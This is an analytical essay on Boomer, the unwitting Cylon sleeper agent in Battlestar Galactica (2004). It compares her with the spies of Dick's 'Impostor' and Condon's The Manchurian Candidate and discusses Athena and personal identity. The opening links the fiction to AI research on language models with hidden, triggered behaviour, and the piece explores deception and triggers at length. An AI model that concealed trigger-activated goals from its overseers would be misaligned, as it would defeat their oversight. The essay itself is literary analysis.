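# Sleeper-agent Cylons in Battlestar Galactica (2004) and the question of unwitting deception

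## What are the Cylons, and what is a sleeper agent?

*Battlestar Galactica* is an American science fiction television series about the survivors of a nuclear attack, who flee through space from the Cylons, the machines that carried it out. Ronald D. Moore developed it from a 1978 series of the same name. The Sci Fi channel showed a miniseries as the pilot on 8 and 9 December 2003, and the series ran for four seasons, from 2004 to March 2009. Humans built the first Cylons, and by the time of the story some Cylons look exactly like people. One of them, a young pilot named Sharon Valerii (call sign "Boomer"), serves aboard the warship that protects the survivors and believes that she is human.

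Boomer is a sleeper agent, whom an enemy has planted among the humans to live an ordinary life until the time comes to act. Unlike most sleeper agents, she doesn't know she is one. She gives her friends a false account of who she is and believes it herself. It isn't obvious whether someone in that position deceives anybody. The question now also comes up outside fiction, because AI researchers have borrowed the term "sleeper agent" for language models with hidden behaviour.

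### The war and the fleet

Moore (2003), in *Battlestar Galactica Series Bible*, set out the history behind the story for the show's writers, nine days after the miniseries began. (A series bible is a planning document. The broadcast episodes depart from this one in places, so it is good evidence of what Moore intended and weaker evidence of what happens on screen.)

In his account, humanity lives on twelve planets, the Twelve Colonies, in a society much like present-day America's. The first Cylons were simple robots that did mining and other dangerous work, and later ones fought as soldiers in the colonies' armies. They grew more capable, became self-aware, and rebelled. During the ten-year war, the Cylons learned to break into computers and networks. In response, the humans went back to simpler technology and built battlestars, large warships whose computers were not networked and were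 about as advanced as an Apple II. The war ended in an armistice. The Cylons left for a world of their own, and each side agreed to send an envoy to a station in deep space. After a few early exchanges, only the human envoy came.

Forty years after the armistice, the Cylons return and destroy the Colonies with nuclear weapons. Cylon malware has already crippled most of the human fleet. The battlestar *Galactica*, an old ship about to become a museum, escapes because its computers were never networked. Its crew gathers a convoy of civilian ships and flees with them. In Moore's plan, the convoy carries about 50,000 people.

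*Galactica*'s commander, William Adama, tells the survivors that he will take them to Earth, a legendary lost colony, and claims the military has kept its location secret. He later admits to the new president, Laura Roslin, that Earth is a myth and that he wanted to give people hope. Adama is lying, because he asserts something he believes to be false. Boomer, who serves on the same ship, lets everyone think she is human. That is also false, but she isn't lying, because she believes it.

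Three other characters matter to Boomer's story. Galen Tyrol runs the hangar deck and is her lover, against regulations. Gaius Baltar is a celebrated scientist who, before the attack, gave his lover access to the Colonies' defence systems without knowing she was a Cylon. He now does whatever it takes to keep that secret. John Cavil, a Cylon who first appears in the second season, comes to lead the faction most hostile to humans.

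### Twelve models, many copies

Before the attack, almost nobody in the Colonies knew that a Cylon could look human. Adama finds out at a munitions depot called Ragnar, where an arms dealer named Leoben falls ill from radiation that doesn't harm people. Without an accident like this, people can't tell a humanoid Cylon from a human by ordinary means.

There are twelve designs, or models, and many copies of each. Copies of one model share a face and a body, but each copy is a separate individual with its own experiences. Boomer is a copy of Number Eight, the model that Grace Park plays. Moore was firm about the separateness. He told his writers never to turn the Cylons into a hive mind like the Borg of *Star Trek*, because what makes them frightening is that they are individuals who nonetheless share a link that humans can't imagine. So whatever another Eight knows or plans, Boomer needn't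 know it. (One of the others, later called Athena, knows from the start that she is a Cylon.)

Moore's idea was that there are twelve Cylon models because the Cylons came to believe in a God and remade themselves in the likeness of their creators, keeping only the human traits they thought worth having. Later seasons give five of the twelve a different history.

When a humanoid Cylon's body dies, its mind passes to a new one, a process the series calls resurrection. Moore reasoned that this would require computer networks able to receive a whole mind from anywhere at a moment's notice, and a spare body always waiting, for a population he put in the millions. He concluded that a society that built all this must have an almost pathological fear of permanent death. Resurrection also changes what it means to be a sleeper, because being killed doesn't end a sleeper's life as it would a human spy's.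 When Boomer is killed, she wakes up among the Cylons and has to go on living as one of them, with the attachments of her human life intact.

Viewers learn that Boomer is a Cylon before she does. In the last scene of the miniseries, a group of Cylons at Ragnar discusses how to find the escaped fleet. Another copy of Boomer, who is herself away with the fleet, walks in and assures them that they will. In a 2008 interview with three law professors, Moore described this reveal as the punch at the end, after the audience had come to love the character (Battlestar Wiki, *Concurring Opinions Interview with Ron Moore and David Eick/Part 3*). The scene leaves open whether Boomer knows what she is, but in the series bible Moore calls her a Cylon sleeper agent who is unaware of her true nature.

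### Sleepers who know and sleepers who don't

The term "sleeper agent" comes from espionage. The US Defense Intelligence Agency's *CI Glossary* (2011), a dictionary for counterintelligence staff, defines a "sleeper" as a spy who is in place in the target area but does no spying until activated. During that wait, which may last years, the sleeper gets a job, makes friends, stays out of contact with the sponsor, and looks like everybody else to the local security service.

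That definition doesn't require the sleeper to know what he is, but real sleepers do know. Jack Barsky lived in the United States as a KGB sleeper from 1978 to 1988, and confessed soon after the FBI arrested him in 1997. The ten Russian agents the FBI arrested in June 2010, some of whom were using invented names, also knew who had sent them.

Real espionage also uses unwitting people. The *CI Glossary* entry for "source" includes people who supply information without knowing that an intelligence service will use it. Baltar was in roughly this position before the attack. He knew that he was passing on defence secrets but was wrong about who was getting them. Boomer is wrong about who she herself is. This kind of deception is much harder than deceiving a man about his girlfriend because it requires control over the person's memory, including her memory of childhood, which is why unwitting sleepers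 are found in fiction.

An unwitting sleeper agent is useful to a storyteller. An ordinary sleeper has to keep her cover story straight and hide her nerves, while an unwitting one has nothing to hide as far as she knows, and can give her cover story honestly under questioning. However, her masters can't brief her beforehand, rely on her judgement, or assume she'd cooperate if she found out. They need a way to make her act that doesn't depend on what she believes or wants. In most such stories this is a trigger, an event or phrase that sets off the hidden part of her.

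The Soviet saboteurs in Pat Frank's thriller *Forbidden Area* (1956) are an in-between case. Conditioning has made them remember their invented American lives as well as they remember their real ones, but they still know which is which.

### Olham and Shaw

Philip K. Dick had already gone further in his short story "Impostor", published in *Astounding Science Fiction* in June 1953. Spence Olham works on a weapon against alien invaders, the Outspacers. A security officer, Major Peters, arrests him and accuses him of being an android that the Outspacers sent in Olham's place, with a bomb inside that a particular phrase will detonate. Olham is sure this is a mistake. He escapes from his captors on the Moon, returns to Earth, and looks for the crashed Outspacer ship, where he expects to find the body of the real android and clear his name. The wreck instead contains a bloody knife and the body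 of the real Olham. He says, "If that's Olham, then I must be...", and those words detonate the bomb.

Olham doesn't know that he is a machine, that the man whose memories he has is dead, or that he is carrying a bomb. He also doesn't know what phrase will detonate it. He sets it off by saying the sentence in which he works out what he is, so correcting his false belief also completes his mission. It would be hard to call him dishonest, because he looks for the evidence in good faith and draws the right conclusion when he finds it.

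In a note reprinted on the website Philip K. Dick Fans, Dick describes the story as his first on the question "Am I a human? Or am I just programmed to believe I am human?" He thought this was a pretty good new idea for science fiction in 1953, but said he had since overused it.

The sleeper agent in Richard Condon's novel *The Manchurian Candidate*, published in April 1959, is human. In 1952, during the Korean War, a Soviet unit captures an American platoon and takes it to Manchuria, where specialists brainwash the men into believing that Sergeant Raymond Shaw saved their lives. Shaw goes home, receives the Medal of Honor and takes a job in journalism. To activate him, someone suggests that he pass the time with a little solitaire. He plays until he turns over the queen of diamonds, then follows any order he is given and remembers nothing afterwards. As a test, his handlers have him murder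 his boss at the newspaper.

Shaw is right about his name, his family and his species. He doesn't know that his heroism never happened, that his captors have conditioned him, or that he has killed people, including two of his own platoon back in Manchuria. Until late in the story, he also doesn't know that his American controller is his mother. Condon also saw that anyone can use a trigger of this kind. A bartender sets Shaw off by accident while telling an anecdote. The woman Shaw loves comes to a party dressed as the queen of diamonds, and he follows her instead of waiting for his mother's orders. Finally, his friend Ben Marco, who is investigating the plot, gets control of him with a pack containing only queens of diamonds.

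The brainwashing wasn't pure fantasy to Condon's readers. The London Review of Books essay *The Manchurian Candidate* connects the 1962 film with the news that American prisoners in Korea had made false confessions and that some had refused to come home. A 1957 *New York Times* story put the number who refused at 21. These reports show why an audience might half believe that someone could create a Raymond Shaw, though they don't show that it was possible.

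Like Olham, Boomer is wrong about what kind of thing she is, and like Shaw, she does harm during periods she can't later remember. It is unclear whether Moore took either idea directly from these works. The influence he acknowledged is *Blade Runner*, which is based on a later Dick novel and features an android, Rachael, with implanted memories. When one of the law professors compared Rachael with Boomer, Moore said the film had figured in his discussions with Eick from the first day, according to the Battlestar Wiki transcript.

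### Television after September 2001

Condon's fears were those of the Korean War and the McCarthy years. American viewers in 2003 had more recent fears from the September 11 attacks. The attacks had ended an earlier revival of *Battlestar Galactica*, which was in pre-production at the time, and two years later Moore built the new version partly around their effect on the country.

Moore says so openly in the bible. With most of the twelve faces still unknown, he told his writers, anyone in the fleet could be a Cylon, and any breakdown or unexplained death might be the work of sleeper agents. He asked how far the survivors would go to root out the traitors among them, and "what will be their version of the Patriot Act?", the October 2001 law that widened the US government's surveillance powers. He had a practical motive too, since he wanted a Cylon raid only about every third episode and agents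 inside the fleet could keep up the tension in between. He also swapped the expected roles of Roslin, the former schoolteacher, and Adama, the soldier. Roslin was to push for increasingly harsh security measures, while Adama defended personal freedoms until he gave way and declared martial law.

The 2008 interviewers, Solove, Desai and Hoffman, took up the same theme. Their introduction quotes *Time* magazine's description of the show as an allegory of the war on terror, complete with "sleeper cells" and civil-liberties crackdowns. Moore and Eick were a little more guarded. Eick said they didn't lift plots from the headlines or aim at literal metaphors, though they couldn't avoid what was creeping into the culture. Moore was more direct about the first season, in which a tribunal set up to find Cylon collaborators runs out of control. He said the story came from watching how readily people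 did what the government asked of them after September 11. For a related reason, he made Adama's father a civil-liberties lawyer, to set Adama apart from the usual fictional commander who comes from a long line of commanders.

The same interview discusses the first-season episode "Flesh and Bone", which shows how an exposed Cylon could expect to be treated. Adama reminds the pilot Kara Thrace that Leoben is a machine before she interrogates a copy of him, who says he has hidden a nuclear bomb in the fleet. She has him beaten and half drowned. Moore told Solove and colleagues that he wanted viewers to lose track of whose side they were on, and Eick said that no other script caused as much friction with the network. The humans in the story have decided that Cylons have no rights, and that would include Boomer, a Cylon who wears their uniform and shares their opinion of Cylons.

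All this explains the hidden enemy better than it explains Boomer's ignorance. Members of the terrorist cells that Americans feared in 2003 knew what they had come to do. The agent who doesn't know she is one comes from the older fiction, and she makes the fleet's security problem much worse because questioning people about their loyalties won't find her. She also gives everyone else a reason to doubt themselves, since if a Cylon can sincerely believe she is human, that belief is poor evidence of being human. Moore planned this doubt for Baltar, whose greatest challenge in the plan for the first season was to face the idea that he might be a Cylon agent too.

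## How does Boomer's hidden programming work?

There are three accounts of Boomer's programming. Moore planned it in the series bible in December 2003, before the first season existed. The episodes of 2004 to 2006 then showed it mostly from her side, as gaps in her memory. In October 2009, seven months after the series ended, the film *The Plan* retold the same events from the Cylons' side and filled in some of the gaps. The accounts agree fairly well about how the Cylons hid the truth from her, but much less about what sets off the hidden part of her and who is in control while it acts.

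### A childhood on Troy

Moore opens Boomer's biography in the series bible with her earliest memory, which is completely fake. In it, she crawls across the artificial grass in her backyard towards the family cat, Mr. Perkles. The memory is vivid, and she sometimes dreams about it.

The rest of Boomer's childhood is also invented. As far as she knows, she grew up on Troy, a mining settlement on a small, barren world at the edge of the Colonies' solar system. Her father was a middle manager at the mine, her mother looked after the home, and she had two younger brothers. She wanted a grander life than Troy could offer, so she applied to the Colonial Academy, did well in the entrance exams, and took a commercial transport to the planet Caprica for her interview. While she napped on the way, explosions tore away the domes that kept out Troy's poisonous atmosphere, killing more than 200,000 people.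 She woke to the news that the whole settlement was gone. Investigators blamed a pocket of methane ignited by the mining.

Boomer slipped onto the transport just before it left Troy, knowing that she was a Cylon and what her mission was. She then went to sleep, and when she woke up, what Moore calls her "cover program" took hold. From then on, she believed she was a normal human with a tragic past.

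The cover program falsifies only Boomer's memories from before the nap, and everything she remembers after it really happened. She spent her first year at the Academy with depression and nightmares, grieving for parents and brothers who had never existed. She struggled through flight school and fell in love with Tyrol, whom Moore calls "quite literally" her first true love, since anyone earlier would have been part of the program. In Moore's plan, she has been on *Galactica* for almost a year by the time of the Cylon attack, while *Sharon Valerii*, on the fan-written Battlestar Wiki, gives her two years there. The article also describes a flashback from the series finale in which she keeps damaging the deck with bad landings, and Adama gives her advice and another chance instead of throwing her out.

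After the disaster, nobody could carry out a background investigation on Troy, so the Academy accepted her on her exam results alone. Out of sympathy, her instructors overlooked her poor grades in the first term, and the flight school took her ahead of several better-qualified candidates. The disaster also made the cover program easier to sustain. Because she remembered her parents as dead, she would not try to phone home and discover that the memory was false, so it could last for years. If she sometimes seemed strange, people would put it down to grief.

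Moore doesn't say whether the Cylons destroyed Troy, and Battlestar Wiki's *Flesh and Bone* still lists it as an open question. Coincidence is hard to believe, though, because Boomer boarded the transport with a cover story that would have collapsed if Troy had survived, and Troy was gone within hours or days.

This part of the 2003 plan lasted through to *The Plan*, which includes a brief flashback to a conversation between Boomer and another Cylon, Gina Inviere, before Boomer became a sleeper. According to Battlestar Wiki's article on *The Plan*, the conversation takes place on a plane before Boomer enters the Academy, and the producers originally meant the scene for the series finale.

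The bible gives Boomer a finished cover story but much less detail about how her programming would work. Moore wrote that in the first season she would have odd lapses in memory, during which she seemed to go places and do things that she couldn't recall later. He didn't write down what would trigger a lapse or whether anyone would be giving her orders. Even her purpose on *Galactica* was to "remain a mystery for some time".

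### The water tanks

The first lapse comes in the second episode, "Water", which aired in Britain in October 2004 and in the United States in January 2005. Boomer finds herself sitting in an equipment room off the flight deck in her flight suit, dripping wet and disoriented. A bag with her uniform in it also contains explosives and detonators. She dries off, gets dressed, goes to a small-arms locker and discovers that six more detonators are missing. When she wishes a deckhand, Cally Henderson, a good evening, Cally tells her it's early morning. Battlestar Wiki's *Water* calls her confusion "genuine and complete", which seems right.

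Boomer panics and tells Tyrol everything, and he concludes that someone is trying to frame her. Then the missing charges go off and tear open *Galactica*'s water tanks. The ship, which 16,000 people in the fleet depend on for their supply, loses over 60% of its water. Tyrol admits to the investigators that this was sabotage. To protect Boomer, he tells them security is so lax that they'll probably never find out who took the explosives, and he unknowingly becomes part of her cover.

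Whatever was controlling Boomer that night could steal explosives, get into the tanks and place the charges, and it left her with no memory of doing so. The episode doesn't show what started it. If the programming is meant to keep her ignorant, it is also odd that it stopped when it did, because she woke up in wet clothes beside a bag of explosives, with evidence of what she had done.

Later in the same episode, the programming interferes with Boomer while she is conscious. Adama sends out Raptors, the small craft that Boomer flies, to look for water on nearby planets. Boomer finds some but struggles to report it, because the Cylon side of her is trying to detonate explosives strapped to her seat. She eventually gets the words out and goes home a hero. Tyrol checks the seat afterwards and finds the explosives. So from the second episode onwards, the programming can either cause a blackout,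 taking over for a stretch of time she later can't remember, or interfere while she is awake and knows what she wants to say. Moore's plan in the bible mentions only the blackouts.

Grace Park, who plays Boomer, described the episode in a 2005 companion book as a struggle between her character's programming and her human side, and said she enjoyed playing the conflict. Lapin-Bertone, in *Grace Park was just as shocked as fans*, reports that Park told a convention audience in 2025 that she hadn't known Boomer was a Cylon until she read it in the script, and that she thought it was a mistake. It's a nice parallel with the character, but it's weak evidence about the performance. Park was remembering something from more than twenty years before, and she learned it from a script, so she had time to prepare and certainly knew by "Water".

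Moore has said that he originally wanted Boomer to realise more slowly that something was wrong, but sped this up while writing this episode. He also wrote on the channel's blog that the first cut ran 10 to 12 minutes too long, and that trimming it muddled some of the logic he had tried to lay out. Baltar's theory of how six small charges could have blown open the tank was one of the things lost. The small details of what she did that night therefore probably can't support much interpretation.

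### The open hatch and the blood test

In the sixth episode, "Litmus", a copy of the Cylon model Doral boards *Galactica* with a group of civilians and blows himself up, killing three people and narrowly missing Adama. His bomb came from the ship's own munitions. The investigators find that someone had left open a hatch leading to the small-arms locker, and Boomer had used that hatch on her way to a secret meeting with Tyrol. Tyrol lies to the board of inquiry, saying he doesn't know whether she left it open. His deckhand Socinus takes the blame and goes to the brig. Tyrol ends his relationship with Boomer and asks her whether she left the hatch open. She refuses to answer, according to Battlestar Wiki's *Litmus*.

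The open hatch is the least certain item in the list of Boomer's sabotage. Her programming may have made her leave it open, she may have been careless on her way to see her lover, or somebody else may have done it. *The Plan* doesn't show who did. The film also makes the hatch matter less, because another Cylon hands Doral a ready-made suicide vest, though the explosives could still have come from the locker.

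By now Boomer has begun to suspect herself. In "Six Degrees of Separation", she finds the word "CYLON" written on the mirror of her locker. She also feels attached to a captured Cylon Raider, a partly biological fighter craft, and gives useful advice on how to understand it. In "Flesh and Bone", she hums to it. When Tyrol asks how she got the idea for her advice, she tells him it's because she's a Cylon, which he doesn't find funny. None of this harms anybody, and it looks more like knowledge or feeling that the cover program has failed to keep out than like part of a mission.

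Later in the episode, Boomer goes to Baltar's laboratory and demands that he test her with the Cylon detector he has been building. He doesn't want to, but Head Six, a vision of his Cylon lover that only he can see and hear, talks him into it. He tests a sample of Boomer's blood and finds that she is a Cylon. Terrified of what she might do if he tells her, he fakes a result showing that she is human.

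The Battlestar Wiki quotes Bradley Thompson, one of the show's writers, on Baltar's motives. Baltar doesn't know whether Cylons share a collective intelligence or can pass information to each other, so exposing Boomer might put him in danger from the others. He decides to leave her alone until he can deal with her safely.

Boomer's programming has little to do with her continued belief that she's human. As far as anyone can see, it doesn't stop her from suspecting the truth, going to the right person and asking for the right test. The test correctly identifies her as a Cylon, but a human lies to her about the result, so she goes on believing she's human, now with better reason than before.

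None of that could have happened in Moore's original plan, because the detector was "a complete hoax". It was meant to give Baltar power, since he could get rid of anyone he chose by "proving" that the person was a Cylon. Neither Boomer nor Baltar would have learned anything about her from a negative result. On screen the detector works, so from the eighth episode onwards Baltar knows she is a Cylon and keeps it to himself.

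Boomer's attitude changed too. Moore had planned for her to discover clues to her nature gradually and to fight them "on an intuitive level". Instead of pursuing the clues, she would try to make a family with Tyrol and a boy called Boxey. In the broadcast series, she has lost Tyrol by the time she takes the test, and she takes it because she wants to find out what she is.

### The shooting of Adama

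Baltar's false result comforts her only briefly. In "Kobol's Last Gleaming, Part I", she points a gun at herself but breaks down in tears before she can fire. She then goes to a scheduled briefing and flies a mission that finds Kobol, the planet humanity is supposed to have come from.

Baltar interrupts her second attempt, and she pretends to be cleaning the gun. According to the dialogue in Battlestar Wiki's *Kobol's Last Gleaming, Part I*, she tells him she is afraid she will hurt someone and feels she ought to be stopped. Baltar knows she has good reason to be afraid. He tells her to listen to her heart and do what she knows to be right, then kisses her on the forehead and walks out. A shot follows, and she survives with a wound to her cheek.

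It isn't clear why Boomer missed. The episode's page on Battlestar Wiki lists three possibilities: her Cylon personality interfered, her human personality lacked the conviction to go through with it, or it was an accident. Her biography on the same wiki states the Cylon explanation as fact but gives no further evidence, so the episode's page is the better guide. A Cylon personality might not even have wanted to stop her. If she died, the Cylons would lose an agent on *Galactica*, but she would return to them safely if a resurrection ship was in range.

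In Part II, Adama visits Boomer in sickbay and asks her to fly a dangerous mission. A basestar, one of the Cylons' large warships, is orbiting Kobol. She and another pilot, Racetrack, are to drop a nuclear bomb into its landing bay. They will approach in a Raptor with a Cylon transponder, so the Cylons will take them for friends. The bomb won't release. Boomer lands inside the basestar to free it by hand and meets about a dozen other copies of Number Eight. She tries to tell them she's human. They tell her she can't escape her destiny. She returns to the Raptor and leaves. None of the copies tries to disarm the bomb, and the explosion destroys the basestar.

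Den of Geek's *Battlestar Galactica season 1 episode 13 review* points out that this meeting removes any doubts Boomer may still have had about being a Cylon, yet she finishes the mission anyway. Under the cover program, then, her loyalty to the fleet outlasts her belief that she is human, at least for the flight home.

Boomer then walks into *Galactica*'s command centre with Racetrack. Adama tells them he's proud of them, and Boomer says "Thank you, sir", pulls out a gun and shoots him twice in the chest.

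According to her biography, meeting the other Eights "apparently" triggered the programming. That is plausible, since the meeting is the last unusual thing to happen to her before the shooting, but the trigger would have had to take effect after a delay. After the meeting she completes an attack on her own side, flies home and replies politely to her commander. Battlestar Wiki's *Kobol's Last Gleaming, Part II* raises a more elaborate possibility in its list of questions. She may have sabotaged the bomb release herself so that she would have to land, and the Cylons may have sacrificed the basestar to get her close to Adama as a hero. The copies' strange indifference to the bomb fits this idea, but the plan seems needlessly elaborate, since Adama had just visited her in sickbay.

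### In the brig and afterwards

Guards seize Boomer at once. Colonel Saul Tigh, Adama's second-in-command, questions her at gunpoint in the next episode, "Scattered". She tells him nothing and asks him to shoot her.

Tigh then begins to suspect that Tyrol is a Cylon too, because of the affair, and puts him in Boomer's cell, as Battlestar Wiki's *Resistance (episode)* describes. Boomer tries to convince Tyrol that her feelings for him were real. Baltar pretends to take a blood sample from Tyrol but injects him with a fast-acting poison, and offers the antidote if Boomer tells him how many other Cylons are in the fleet. She protests that she doesn't know. When Tyrol is almost dead, she says there are eight, and Baltar revives him. She may have made up the number to save Tyrol, or some of her hidden side's knowledge may have reached her under pressure.

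Soon afterwards, while guards are moving Boomer to a new cell, Cally steps out of a jeering crowd and shoots her. Boomer dies in Tyrol's arms, telling him she loves him. Here too it's hard to find any sign that her programming is directing her toward a mission.

In "Downloaded", later in the second season, Boomer wakes up in a new body among the Cylons, who regard her as a hero, though she doesn't want to be one. She calls herself Sharon, not Eight, and moves back into her old apartment on Caprica. This disturbs a Number Three so much that she suggests "boxing" Boomer, which means putting her mind into storage instead of letting her live on in a body.

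The bible gives a reason to expect something else. The Cylon who boarded the transport at Troy knew her mission and was apparently willing to carry it out, and the cover program was supposed to be a disguise that she wore without knowing it. Take away the disguise and the original agent ought to come back. Instead, the person who wakes up is the pilot from *Galactica*, who now knows that she's a Cylon and is miserable about it. Perhaps this isn't so surprising. Only her childhood was invented, and the years since then have given her friends, a career and a lover, all of them real. (She does come to work against the people of *Galactica* later in the series, and by then she knows perfectly well what she is.)

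### Cavil's elephant

The episodes never show Boomer during a blackout, but the film *The Plan* does. Jane Espenson wrote it, and Edward James Olmos, who plays Adama, directed it. In the film, Cavil has been living on *Galactica* since soon after the attack, posing as a priest and secretly giving orders to the other Cylons in the fleet. He tells them that one of the fleet's Eights is a sleeper and that he'll speak to her himself.

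Cavil uses a small carved elephant to control whether Boomer knows she is a Cylon. When she finds the figure in her locker, it apparently makes her aware of what she is and lets her remember her conversation with Gina Inviere. She goes to Cavil and talks to him as one Cylon to another. When he has finished with her, he uses the elephant again, and she goes back to believing she's human.

While she is switched on, Boomer can still make plans and question orders. The attack on the water tanks is her own idea. Cavil wants her to die carrying it out, but she argues that her cover is better than the Cylons expected, citing her relationship with Tyrol as proof. Cavil laughs, because Tyrol is a Cylon too and neither of the lovers knows it. Then he tells her to kill herself anyway. She places the charges but comes back alive, soaking wet, and admits that she is reluctant to destroy the fleet. Cavil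 is annoyed. He scolds her and switches her back, so the timing is his decision and not set by her programming. "Water" begins at roughly this point, so the film explains why she wakes up with wet clothes and explosives.

The elephant restores Boomer's knowledge. Unlike Raymond Shaw's queen of diamonds, it doesn't make her obey, so Cavil has to rely on her skill and her loyalty to the Cylons. He can brief her before each job and make use of her judgement, but she can also use it to disagree with him.

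The table compares the episodes with the film.

| Event | What Boomer knows in the episode | What sets off the programming in the episode | What *The Plan* adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bombing of the water tanks ("Water") | Nothing until she wakes up wet, with explosives | Not shown | Cavil brings out her knowing side with the elephant |
| Struggle in the Raptor ("Water") | She has found water and can't easily report it | Apparently, finding the water | No explanation |
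| Open hatch ("Litmus") | She used the hatch; she won't tell Tyrol whether she left it open | Unclear whether the programming was involved | Doral gets his bomb vest from Cavil |
| "CYLON" on the mirror ("Six Degrees of Separation") | Someone has written it | Unclear whether the programming was involved | Her knowing side suspects that she wrote it herself |
| Baltar's test ("Flesh and Bone") | She suspects she's a Cylon, then believes his false result | The programming plays no visible part | No explanation |
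| Suicide attempts ("Kobol's Last Gleaming, Part I") | She is afraid that she'll hurt someone | Unclear whether the programming spoiled her shot | She is torn by grief and confusion; the film leaves out Baltar's encouragement |
| Shooting of Adama ("Kobol's Last Gleaming, Part II") | She has just met her copies | Possibly that meeting | Cavil wanted Adama dead and is angry that she failed to kill him |
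| Imprisonment and death ("Resistance") | Everyone around her knows she's a Cylon | No sign of a trigger | Cavil visits her cell and switches her back before she dies |
| Resurrection ("Downloaded") | She is a Cylon, and she hates it | No sign of a trigger | Outside the film's story |

The elephant can't explain everything. Cavil isn't in the Raptor when Boomer fights to report the water, so either the knowing side of her can surface without him or she has further programming not mentioned in the film. The shooting raises the same problem, because Battlestar Wiki's scene-by-scene summary includes no meeting with Cavil between her success against the basestar and the shots in the command centre.

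When Cavil comes to the brig to reproach Boomer, she first claims that she isn't fully in control of herself, but later admits that she doesn't want to go on with the genocide and that her human life attracts her. According to the Battlestar Wiki biography, she had to turn herself mentally into a Centurion, one of the Cylons' robot soldiers, before she could shoot Adama, because even her Cylon side cared about him. A Number Six later teases Cavil that Boomer shot Adama "not very accurately, since she loved him". All this makes the shooting a half-hearted act by someone who knew what she was doing, though a viewer who had seen only the first season could just as reasonably have thought she was a machine carrying out an instruction.

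Cavil then wishes her well and restores her sleeper programming for the last time. It's unclear what the programming could still do. Boomer has met a dozen copies of herself and shot her commander in front of witnesses, and the whole ship knows she's a Cylon, so the program can't plausibly make her believe again that she is human. At most, it could make her forget Cavil and their agreement, which would protect only him.

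Contributors to the wiki think *The Plan* establishes that Boomer attacked the fleet by a will of her own, which her human persona couldn't see. Before the film came out, they write, nobody could tell whether she had acted on such a will or as a mindless drone. Their reading of the finished story is fair. The film also fits her blackouts, because losing a few hours would feel the same to her whether an automaton or a thinking person had been in control.

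The film is much weaker evidence of what Moore and his writers had in mind when they made the first season. Espenson wrote it to fit episodes that already existed, and the filmmakers re-edited old scenes to suit the new story. Moore's biography of Boomer and his plan for her first season don't mention a handler, an elephant or a second personality with its own opinions. They describe a Cylon who knows her mission until the nap, then becomes a pilot who doesn't know it. Between 2003 and 2009, the story changed so that Boomer was still that Cylon some of the time, rather than only before the nap.

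## How do other Cylons who pass as human differ from Boomer?

Boomer doesn't know she is a Cylon, and she carries hidden instructions. Other Cylons in the series have only one of these traits, or neither.

| Character | Knows what he or she is? | Carries hidden instructions? |
|---|---|---|
| Boomer, until her exposure | No, or only at times (*The Plan*) | Yes |
| Athena, another Number Eight | Yes, from the start | She says not, and nothing on screen contradicts her |
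| The "Final Five": Saul Tigh, Galen Tyrol, Samuel Anders, Tory Foster and Ellen Tigh | Not until late in the story | None shown |
| Gaius Baltar, a human | Suspects that he may be a Cylon | No |
| Boomer, after her resurrection | Yes | None shown |

### Athena and Helo

Karl "Helo" Agathon, Boomer's co-pilot, stays behind on Caprica when her Raptor leaves during the attack. The Cylons want to find out whether a Cylon and a human can have a child, so they send him another Number Eight, who pretends to be Boomer and stages a rescue. Helo has never heard of Cylons that look human, so he thinks his friend has come back for him.

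Battlestar Wiki's *Sharon Agathon* describes the operation over the first season. The Cylons fake a military radio signal to draw the pair to a well-stocked fallout shelter, where they hope Helo will settle down with her. He keeps looking for a way off the planet, so they make him think Cylons have captured her. If he doesn't try to save her, the experiment has failed and they'll kill him. He does save her, and the two become lovers. Her next orders are to keep him at a cabin in the woods, or kill him if he tries to leave, but by then she has fallen in love with him and she runs away with him.

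Athena (she gets the name much later) deceives Helo in the ordinary sense. She knows she isn't the woman he remembers, and she works to keep him from finding out. She keeps hiding it even after she turns against the Cylons. Helo learns the truth only when he runs into another Eight.

Because Athena knows what she is, she can also bargain. When she reaches the fleet, Roslin orders her thrown out of an airlock, and she saves herself by offering to find the Tomb of Athena, a site on Kobol that Roslin is looking for. On Kobol, a conspirator named Meier gives her a gun and asks her to help kill Adama. She pretends to agree, aims at Adama, and then shoots Meier. According to Battlestar Wiki's summary of *Home, Part II*, she tells Adama that she has no hidden protocols waiting to be activated and that, unlike Boomer, she knows what she is and makes her own decisions.

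That last assurance is weaker evidence than it sounds. Athena knows that she is a Cylon, but she may not know everything that other Cylons have put in her head, and Boomer could sincerely have given Adama the same assurance in her first year at the Academy. Athena's later conduct is better evidence. She helps to disable a force of Cylon fighters, and in the third season Adama makes her an officer. When she asks how he knows that she won't betray him, he says that he doesn't, and that "that's what trust is".

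She does keep some secrets, but she knows what she is holding back and why. She refuses to name the other Cylons in the fleet, and when she believes the humans have killed her baby, she recognises Cavil and says nothing.

### Are the two Sharons one person?

Athena can impersonate Boomer so well because she has Boomer's memories, at least up to the point where Helo stayed behind. She remembers getting her pilot's wings and her first trip aboard *Galactica*, although she had never been there. Boomer hadn't died yet, so the Cylons can't have taken these memories during a resurrection. Jerold Abrams, a contributor to Eberl's *Battlestar Galactica and Philosophy* (2008), infers that the Cylons had somehow backed up Boomer's memories into other Eights. If so, Boomer was unwittingly giving the Cylons information as well as carrying out sabotage for them.

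In a chapter in the same collection (pages 64 to 74), Amy Kind considers what this means for the idea that Boomer and Athena are different people. Her title comes from Athena's words to Adama, "I'm Sharon, but I'm a different Sharon." Kind first separates two senses of "identical". Twins are identical in their qualities but are still two people. She asks about the other sense, in which someone today is the same person they were ten years ago.

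Some philosophers think that having the same body makes someone the same person over time, and others think psychological continuity does. Only the second view fits Cylons, because a Cylon who resurrects has lost her old body, yet everyone on the show treats her as the same individual. In John Locke's classic version of this view, if I remember an experience from the inside, I am the person who had it.

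Boomer and Athena are plainly different people. They want different things and can't read each other's thoughts, and Athena will do anything to save her daughter, Hera, while Boomer threatens to break the child's neck. Yet both remember from the inside the day the young pilot received her wings. By Locke's test, each is therefore the same person as that pilot, so they must also be the same person as each other.

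Copying alone is a poor reason to discount Athena's memories, because resurrection also works by copying. If copied memories didn't count, Boomer's wouldn't count after her first death either, and no Cylon would ever have survived dying.

Kind instead uses Derek Parfit's argument in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that identity isn't what matters in survival. Suppose the Cylons download one mind into two bodies. The two new people aren't identical to each other, so they can't both be identical to the original. Yet each has everything an ordinary resurrection would have preserved, so it would be odd to say the original had died. Kind concludes that if Boomer died for good, she would to some degree survive in Athena.

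I find this persuasive as far as it goes, though it doesn't make Athena answerable for the shooting of Adama.

She has no memory of it, and she thinks Boomer is alive in *Galactica*'s brig until Meier tells her otherwise. The case also shows that Cylons who share memories can differ in honesty. Boomer sincerely but wrongly believes that her childhood memories are of her own past, while Athena knows that her memories of *Galactica* come from someone else and uses them to fool Helo.

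### Model minority and yellow peril

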